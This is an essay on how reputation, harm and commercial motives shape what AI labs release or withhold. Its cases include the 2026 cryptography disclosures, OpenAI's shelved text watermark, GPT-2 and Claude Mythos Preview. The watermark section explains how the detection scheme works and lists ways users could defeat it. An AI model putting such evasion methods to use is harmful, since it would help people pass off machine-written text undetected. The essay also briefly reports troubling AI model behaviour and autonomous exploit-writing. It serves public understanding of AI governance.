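# How reputation and funding shape what AI researchers release and withhold

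## What AI developers release and what they can hold back

A release decision is a choice about whether, when, with whom and in how much detail to share an AI model, a method, a test result or information about an incident. Companies, universities and governments all make these decisions, and outsiders often have to guess at the reasons. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the makers of the Claude and ChatGPT assistants, announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. A working method would help attackers for as long as anyone still runs the affected systems. Earlier, four people close to the matter had told the magazine WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the damage AI might do to the economy, according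 to a report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team. If the four are right, the company held back findings that would have made its product look bad but would not have endangered anyone.

A reader outside the company cannot easily tell one kind of silence from the other. This matters because the public evidence on AI risk, meaning everything outsiders can read and check, consists largely of what developers chose to publish.

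### The objects of release

Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, make the most important release decisions. A lab that has finished a model can publish or withhold much more than the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a system into access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them build a copy. A company can also withhold information about incidents and the opinions of its staff, which that scheme does not cover. The full list follows.

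- Model weights, the numbers that training fixes and that a computer needs to run the model. Independent researchers need them to take a model apart and test it without asking the developer's leave.
- Access through a product, such as a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send queries to the model. Customers need it for their work, and outside testers need it to check what the company claims.
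- Training methods. Scientists need these to repeat a result, and safety researchers need them to trace a fault to its cause.
- Code and data. Auditors need the data to look for bias, and writers and artists need it to learn whether a company trained on their work.
- Capability results, meaning measurements of what a model can do. Governments and employers need them early, since defences against a new ability take time to build.
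- Safety results, meaning tests of how a model fails or what harm it could do. Regulators and parents, among others, need them before a product reaches users; Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) concerns a result of this kind.
- Incident reports, accounts of something that went wrong in use or in testing. Other developers need them to look for the same fault in their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of troubling behaviour by its models under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).
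- Staff members' own views. Legislators and journalists need them because employees see models and tests that nobody else sees.

Developers report many of their test results in a system card, a document that covers a model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that firms often published a technical paper with a new model, describing its innovations and benchmark scores, and added a "model card" only more recently. *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an explainer on The AI Downside, a website critical of the industry, traces the idea to a 2019 research paper that based it on the warning labels on food and electronics. According to the explainer, the card for OpenAI's GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. That is real information, but the company that sells the model also writes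 the card and chooses what goes into it, and no independent auditor checks the result.

When a lab uses a model only in-house, there is no product launch to prompt a system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of such models. Some of this information could go into system cards, and some into the periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union call for, though only regulators would see those reports.

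### From full publication to secrecy

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. It also says that the label "open-source" covers everything from weights that anyone may download to a release that includes the training data and every other component. Solaiman's scale of model release, which the later literature often borrows, has six levels.

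| Level | What outsiders get | Early examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or restricted versions first, the full model later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use on the developer's own servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from other software, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
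| Downloadable | Weights to run elsewhere, with other components missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Further down the table, developers have less control over the model and outsiders can check more of it. With an API, a company can log queries, limit their rate and cut off users who misbehave. Researchers can still learn a fair amount this way. The research collective EleutherAI, for example, used OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models. Downloadable weights allow much deeper study if the researcher has a machine large enough to run them, but they also let users remove safety controls, and the developer has few ways to detect this.

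Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller or restricted versions to the full one, while watching for misuse. The pauses are meant to give the developer and its partners time to study harms. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Solaiman estimates that serious study of social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A leak can end the schedule early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and intended to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

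Under restricted access, a developer lets only chosen users run a model, as Anthropic recently did with Claude Mythos Preview. When these users reach the model through an interface that the developer controls, the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. Restriction works less well when users download the model's weights, because colleagues pass them along, and even with a hosted model, users can share passwords or screens. Solaiman still considers restriction a useful barrier. The larger objection is that it gives the company the power to decide who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer such access tiers instead.

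A scale of access to models doesn't cover a lab's decisions about releasing results. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) break any release down into its content, timing and distribution, which applies to findings as well as models. In the cryptography case, the companies gave the US government an early report and later gave the public a short statement that omitted the methods, so the finding was neither fully published nor fully secret.

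Developers can release a model without publishing its test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models and business practices. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which let outsiders download their models, averaged 30. IBM, which also develops open models, scored 95. The 13 companies tended to report that they had run evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

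The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had not graded before, which may explain part of the fall. But part of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

### Who decides and who presses

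A lab's leaders make the final decision on most of its releases. A release brings them customers and standing, but it also lets rivals copy the work and critics test it. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described pressures both to release and to withhold. The need to sell and a culture of boasting about new abilities encourage release, while a model kept in-house can speed up the lab's own research. The incentive to disclose information looks modest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one.

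Communications and legal staff have to deal with a bad headline or a lawsuit but get little credit for a useful paper, so they usually have reason to be cautious. They influence releases partly through publication review, in which an employer or funder checks research before it can be published. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has formal rules for this review. A team's place in the company hierarchy may also matter. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

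Researchers build careers on published work, and those inside a company need its permission to publish. They can leave. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for threats to public safety. Leaving does not always free a person to talk. Many DeepMind employees in London signed a clause against disparaging the company as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, an account of reporting by the Washington Post. One of them told the Post that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about possible harms. Google says that it does not hold people to the clause once they have left and that new recruits now sign different terms, according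 to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits the research engineer Sofia Liguori with helping to force Google to change its position on former staff.

University researchers build their careers on publishing and rarely have a model to sell, which makes them natural critics of the labs. They also depend on companies for access to models and on outside funders, and some move into industry. Kevin Klyman of Stanford, the second author of the transparency index, began a role at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised every score before that date, Klyman took no further part, and a co-author independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. The precautions were sensible, and the need for them shows how small the field is. Funders, whether foundations, companies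 or public agencies, want work that serves their purpose and does not embarrass them, and some have staff who write about release themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had 26 authors, who came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, among other places.

Governments want early warning of dangerous abilities and may prefer that nobody else gets the details. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose on cryptography and when. Officials also have an interest in calm, as do investors, who can lose money on a research finding before anyone knows what it means. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets in the days before the joint statement, and that the government and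 the two labs then coordinated to quiet the fears.

### How the field moved away from open publication

In the 2010s AI researchers expected one another to publish. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the protest against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to put its papers behind a paywall, and the leading conferences that had begun to demand code and data. But practice was always looser than this norm. Few labs consistently published systems that others could run, or enough detail for a straightforward replication, and labs chose which results to promote, often for practical and commercial reasons. In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues made an organised case for holding back some work because it could cause harm, and urged the field to explore assessing risks before publication and licensing access centrally. Google said in 2019 that it generally sought to share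 its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse. In February of that year OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full GPT-2, and researchers disagreed about whether that was prudence or hype.

Solaiman found that developers usually released generative systems openly from 2018 until GPT-2's staged release, and that closed or limited access was more common from then until 2022, especially for large companies' powerful models. Worry about misuse may explain part of this, but the most powerful models were also the most valuable, so the trend alone doesn't show how much was due to caution and how much to commercial interest. By late 2026 the leading labs were keeping back stronger models than the ones they sold. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre,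 *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all. One researcher in the 2026 interviews expected labs to keep back their largest models because selling them is uneconomic and invites distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know least about internal models.

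## Harm, reputation and other reasons for withholding

### Five kinds of reason

People withhold a model or a finding to avoid a consequence they expect from releasing it. Their reasons differ in what that consequence is and who would bear it, and most fall into five kinds.

| Kind of reason | What the owner expects from release | Example of something withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | Probable injury to others | A way to break encryption that banks still use |
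| Reputation-based | A change in how the owner looks | A test in which the company's chatbot gave children bad advice |
| Competitive | A gain for rivals | A cheaper way to train models |
| Financial | A loss of money by some route other than rivals or reputation | A feature that users would dislike |
| Legal | A breach of law or contract, a lawsuit or a penalty | Data that the company copied without permission |

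Injury here includes lost money and lost privacy as well as bodily harm. The injury must be probable, because almost any research could hurt someone. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite a stricter standard from the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, under which researchers should restrict publication when misuse is highly likely and would endanger public health or safety.

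Most of a company's reasons for withholding something come down to money, so the definitions classify them by how the release would affect the company's finances. A company has a reputation-based reason to hide a bad test result if customers would leave because the result lowered their opinion of the company. It has a financial reason to shelve a new feature if customers would leave because the feature annoyed them. A legal reason often has someone else's reason behind it. A company that obeys an export ban on dangerous technology has a legal reason, while the officials who wrote the ban may have had a harm-based one.

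A company may withhold a result because it fears looking careless, or because it hopes that withholding will make it look powerful or responsible. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies in September 2026 trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first. Investors could take that as a sign of strength, and officials could take it as a sign of care. The warning could still be true, since a company with a truly dangerous model would have to say much the same thing.

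### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A harm-based reason for withholding research holds only if release would do more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyzed what determines this. They start from the premise that one publication can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people who want to stop them, so the balance of harm and good depends on which group gains more.

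Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another, or if they can't understand it or lack the money or skill to apply it. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use a result but not skilled enough to have found it. Who they are depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight is most useful to capable attackers who were close to finding it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

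Researchers often add that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, since every lab could use it to excuse itself. They suggest researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

Defenders gain if a publication alerts them to a danger they didn't know about or gives them ideas for a defence. Either helps only if a good defence exists and they can get it to the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

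The answers to these questions favor publishing ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fixes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker first and then tell everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication in which a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in the researcher's field. Uranium enrichment is the extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

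Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research is closer to the lock than to the software flaw, because AI imitates people and so exploits social habits. In one case, criminals telephoned a company using a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection has limits. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study defences. When the team removed the articles that Grover's detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on them. To catch fake voices, a phone company might have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. Publication also tells defenders less, because they are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers could have made the discovery themselves.

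Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction" of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their reasoning is careful, but it rests on analogies and a handful of examples, not on a count of how often misuse followed publication. They consider only the security benefits of openness, and they say that a full decision must also weigh others, such as scientific progress and the chance to hold labs to account.

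The argument is much weaker when a company hides a test that its own product failed. Most such results are no use to an attacker, and the remedy is to fix the product. In an appendix on accidental harm, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a developer might delay releasing a faulty text generator until researchers had solved the problem. Their reason for delaying the release hardly justifies concealing the fault.

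### Testing a stated reason

An owner can give a sound reason for releasing or withholding a model without having acted on it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended the full and immediate release of a Salesforce model by arguing that such models were dangerous, so researchers needed access to guard against them. He may have honestly changed his mind, but since he still favoured release after reversing his reason, it is fair to ask whether either reason led him to that conclusion.

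One way to find out is to take away the consequence that the owner mentions and ask whether the decision would change.

- Suppose nobody could trace the result to its owner. If the owner would then publish, the real worry was probably reputation, or perhaps a lawsuit.
- Suppose release could hurt nobody, but the embarrassment stayed the same. If the owner would still withhold, harm was not the only reason.
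- Suppose rivals already had it. If the owner would then publish, it was probably guarding a lead. This test is less clean than the others, because a secret that several companies hold is also more likely to reach attackers, which weakens the harm-based reason too.

Outsiders can't run these experiments, but they occasionally get something close to one when the same company handles two similar findings and only one is dangerous. Otherwise they have to rely on outward signs.

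The most useful sign of whether a result was withheld to prevent harm is what the owner cuts. Fear of misuse justifies removing the details an attacker could use, and a company can usually do that and still publish the conclusion. Withholding the conclusion too needs an explanation, for example that merely knowing an attack exists would tell others where to look. Private warnings are another sign, because an owner worried about harm has good reason to tell the people who could fix the problem. So is a condition for later release, since many dangers end once a fix is in place, while an embarrassing result stays embarrassing. A company is also more believable if it gives up sales or scientific credit by staying silent than if it profits from the silence.

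### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are in the mathematics of the affected methods, so no software update will remove them. Operators have to replace those methods with the "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies planned to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this is a lock problem, because a good defence exists but takes a long time to install.

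The harm-based reason for withholding the methods is strong and, as far as an outsider can judge, holds up under the tests. The methods would be just as dangerous if nobody knew who had found them. The two companies are direct rivals that made the discovery separately, and each withheld its methods even though the other had also found weaknesses. They were therefore unlikely to be mainly protecting a lead over each other, though they may still have wanted one over everyone else.

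Anthropic's other work comes close to a real experiment in which the harm disappears. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which the company published in July 2026, describes two attacks that affected no system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a set of results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It had shown them two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The members released their verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the results.

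The main result was a new attack for quantum computers, whose importance is theoretical. Against even the smallest versions of the two US standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with over 300 digits. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, though they are also impractical. The new attack compares better with older ones as the structured blocks in a lattice system grow, but the standards fix each block's size at 256 and add more blocks for extra security. The panel expected improvements to the attack and advised everyone to continue with the switch. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel took Anthropic's failure to find a quantum attack on less structured lattice systems, along with other results in the set, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It urged labs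 to report routinely what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent.

Anthropic published the cryptographic attacks that threatened nobody and withheld those that posed a threat, as one would expect if its reason was to prevent harm. But all of these results flattered the company by showing that its models can do original mathematics, so we can't infer from them whether it would publish a harmless result that made it look bad.

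Besides their methods, the companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, for which the harm-based reason is weaker. On 2 December, three days before their statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster. On the same day, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

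The NSA's guidance listed algorithms for operators to look for. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the list with the agency's older advice and noticed that it included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, but not RSA, the other main method. Within hours, he concluded that the curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (Valsorda, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and couldn't give all the details. He told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

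If Valsorda was right, any competent attacker knew by that evening where to look, and the continued silence about names protected little. The silence also did harm. Soghoian argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the lack of solid information was causing panic, and that a rushed switch would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. The US standards agency NIST put out a short statement on 3 December, but it named no algorithms either. Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Official confirmation is more useful to an attacker than a good guess, because the attacker then knows the effort will be worthwhile. But that advantage seems small compared with the harm to the many ordinary operators who had to guess which systems to fix first.

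The companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery. It is hard to see how this prevents harm, since a date doesn't help anyone break a cipher. The dates might reveal something about how fast the unreleased models work, or how long the companies and the government had known before they warned the public. Outsiders can't tell which of these the companies had in mind.

The private warning is also an ambiguous sign. The companies were right to tell the government, which could speed up the switch, but the NSA has an interest in weaknesses it can exploit. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency had known of these for years, which only people with access to classified information could confirm. He also understands that the outside experts who know the details had to promise secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they talked. Their silence may have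 as much to do with their careers as with the danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for publishing the methods later, and they may soon have less say over whether to publish. Two people familiar with the plans said that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' research into AI-powered cryptography, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) reported that the agency had already told the labs to stop such work. If binding rules follow, the labs will have a legal reason to withhold their methods, and outsiders will learn much less from their silence about what they would have chosen themselves. The dispute also matters for reading the joint statement, in which the companies defended their testing as good practice and cited the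 cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is reasonable, but a lab that wanted to keep regulators away from its research would also make it.

### OpenAI's text watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool that could recognise text written by ChatGPT and had not released it. According to the newspaper, staff had debated the tool for about two years, and it had been ready for about a year.

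The tool relies on a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. In a public lecture in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on the scheme at OpenAI, explained how to replace this draw with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The model picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Over many draws, each word still comes up as often as its probability implies, so readers notice nothing. Someone who has the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen words have unusually high values of r. Each word adds only a little evidence, so detection needs a fairly long passage.

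The Journal reported that the tool was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure alone doesn't show how often innocent students would be accused. If the tool wrongly flagged one human-written essay in a thousand, there would be 10,000 false accusations for every ten million essays students wrote themselves.

In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69 percent expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

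OpenAI told the Journal that the method was technically promising but carried risks that it was weighing while it looked into alternatives. In an update to a post on its website, it said the watermark held up well when someone paraphrased parts of a text, but a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or telling ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, but it did not mention the risk of losing users in the update.

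Some of these worries are about harm, and they have some force. A student with weak English who uses ChatGPT to polish an essay could get into trouble even if the detector worked perfectly. The Journal reported that staff also struggled to decide who should have the detector. If only a few people had it, it would be of little use, but if many did, someone might work out the pattern. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar reason against making detectors freely available. The point about evasion is different, because it shows only that the tool would do less good. The tool would still catch a student who pastes ChatGPT's answer straight into an essay.

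Even if nobody would suffer a false accusation or a stigma, OpenAI would still have had financial and competitive reasons for withholding the watermark. In a survey, nearly a third of its users said they would use its product less if it had a watermark and a rival's didn't. Outsiders can't know whether that would have been enough by itself, but OpenAI took the trouble to measure it. The test of the untraceable owner doesn't help here, because a company can't put a watermark in its own product anonymously.

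From the outside, OpenAI's withholding looks worse than that in the cryptography case. Aaronson had already made the general method public, so little was left to protect except the key and the details of the working version. Yet OpenAI also withheld its accuracy figure and its surveys, which the public learned of from a newspaper. It set no condition for release. Staying silent lost it no customers and may have helped it keep some.

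Google has since tested part of OpenAI's reasoning. In October 2024 its researchers published a text watermark called SynthID-Text in *Nature*, after trying it on about 20 million responses from the company's Gemini chatbot, and released the code. Users' ratings showed no meaningful difference between marked and unmarked responses. OpenAI had still not released its own tool at that point. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. Where regulators enforce this, users who dislike watermarks will have fewer rival products without them to switch to, so companies will have much less commercial reason to withhold them.

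### Why motive does not settle the matter

Both cases involve several reasons at once, which makes it misleading to test them by removing only one. A lab might have a finding that is both dangerous and embarrassing, where either would be enough to keep it secret. If the danger were removed, the lab would still withhold the finding and would seem to be protecting its image, whereas if only the embarrassment were removed, it would seem to be protecting the public. Both explanations are true, but someone who ran only one test would miss the other. People within a company may also have different reasons, so a security researcher, a lawyer and a sales manager can all vote against release without agreeing on why.

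A good reputation can also help a lab prevent harm. A lab that the public distrusts may lose its careful researchers to other employers, and officials may stop listening to it. If that lab was more cautious than its rivals, the world could be worse off. Leaders who believe this can hide a bad result and sincerely think they are acting for safety. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any embarrassing fact, and it depends on the lab being more careful than its rivals, which outsiders can't check if the lab hides the evidence. The argument is more convincing when the lab can name a specific loss it would suffer, and when it tells a regulator or an independent auditor what it is keeping from the public.

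Companies can also learn to imitate the outward signs of responsible withholding. A communications department can brief an official, cut a technical appendix and promise a review. Whittlestone and Ovadya would rely less on judging motives and more on established procedures for deciding what to publish, so that labs can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

Whether a decision to withhold was right depends mostly on its consequences, not its motive. A company that keeps a dangerous method secret purely to stay ahead of its rivals protects the public just as well as one that does so out of conscience. People with the best intentions can also withhold a warning that others needed, and the decision not to name the affected algorithms may prove to be an example. OpenAI may have been right to shelve its watermark if false accusations would have done more damage than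 undetected cheating, even if its deciding reason was the fear of losing users. Motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do next, since one that withheld a dangerous method only because it was valuable can be expected to release it once selling it is more profitable.

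## Is "too dangerous to release" a form of publicity?

Critics have argued since 2019 that AI companies call their models too dangerous to release mainly for publicity, because the warning also advertises the model's power.

1. Claims of danger bring a lab attention, money or political influence.
2. Labs know this.
3. Either the lab overstates the danger, or something else explains its decision, such as a shortage of computing power or the behaviour of a rival.
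4. The safety reason is therefore a pretext, meaning a reason that the lab gives in public but that did not move it.

The first two steps establish only a motive. Surgeons earn money by recommending operations, but some patients still need them. The third step alone doesn't establish the fourth. A lab may overstate a danger by honest mistake, or it may lack the chips to sell a model that it also considers dangerous. To show that the danger is a pretext, critics need evidence that the lab would have released the model if danger had been the only obstacle.

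It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that outsiders should learn little from the announcement. How much they should learn depends on how much a lab loses by withholding a model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab with a truly dangerous model would withhold it nine times out of ten. If withholding loses a lab nothing and brings good press, a lab with an ordinary model might do the same six times out of ten. The first lab is then only 1.5 times as likely as the second to make the announcement, and a reader who started at even odds should end up 60 percent confident that the danger is real. If a lab would lose so much by withholding that one with an ordinary model would do it only one time in ten, the ratio is nine and the same reader should end up 90 percent confident.

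### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), lists the uses the company had feared, including fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media.

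Newspapers shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and several well-known researchers, including François Chollet, then at Google, criticized OpenAI. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia and taught at Caltech, said that OpenAI had no evidence that the model could do such damage, and that it was spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University considered the technology ordinary and found it odd that OpenAI behaved as though it alone had such a model, when many groups were building similar ones. OpenAI answered that it was running an experiment. It admitted that it might have made the wrong decision about this model, but it expected the field to need rules for publishing dangerous work eventually and wanted to start practising.

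OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 drew attention. The company had briefed reporters beforehand, so it must have expected some, though labs also brief reporters about harmless results. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI after the announcement, in July 2019, but the timing doesn't show that the warning attracted the investment.

OpenAI later published evidence against its own warning about misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, but only a few explicit public plans and no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the time of the May release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. They also believed that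 press coverage of OpenAI's original announcement had prompted the discussion of misuse.

This result is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI withheld the full model for most of the period, so its monitoring mainly showed how people used the smaller ones. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, don't plan their operations in public forums, and OpenAI said it could not rule out misuse by them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

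Lipton's point that the technology was ordinary held up better. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not stop a motivated group from building the larger models.

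OpenAI's conduct is still hard to explain if its warning was only a pretext for publicity. Withholding the model lost the company no sales, because it had no product to sell, so outsiders can infer little from that decision alone. But OpenAI then negotiated agreements with four outside institutions to study the model, including Cornell University and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. It published what it learned, including findings that made the original warning look excessive. If it had wanted only headlines, it could have stopped in February. Other developers also became more cautious. The team behind Grover, the fake-news model, released it in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, decided not to release some of its own models. This is the kind of influence the first premise describes, but it is also what OpenAI had said it hoped for.

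### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic made a much larger claim about a much more valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced but did not put on general sale. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser, and could chain several flaws into one attack. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, puts the size of the programme at more than $100 million.

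The restriction also kept out most of the people who could have checked the claim. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who complained about this and suspected hype. The expert wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had launched without a catastrophe following. Critics called podcast host Rob Wiblin's early explainer video about Mythos alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered "50/50" when asked whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

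The AI Security Institute, a British government body, got to test the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so in simulated attacks with many steps. But owners of important systems most needed to know whether it could meaningfully attack well-defended networks. Quinn wrote for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine this, though it had watched the model break into vulnerable networks.

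In June Epoch AI confirmed part of Anthropic's claim. It found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5, so the sceptics' comparison held for some benchmarks but not for this more important skill. The gain in finding flaws was unclear. Project Glasswing had produced a burst of newly catalogued vulnerabilities, but spending on the search had also surged, and nobody could tell how much of the burst was due to the model.

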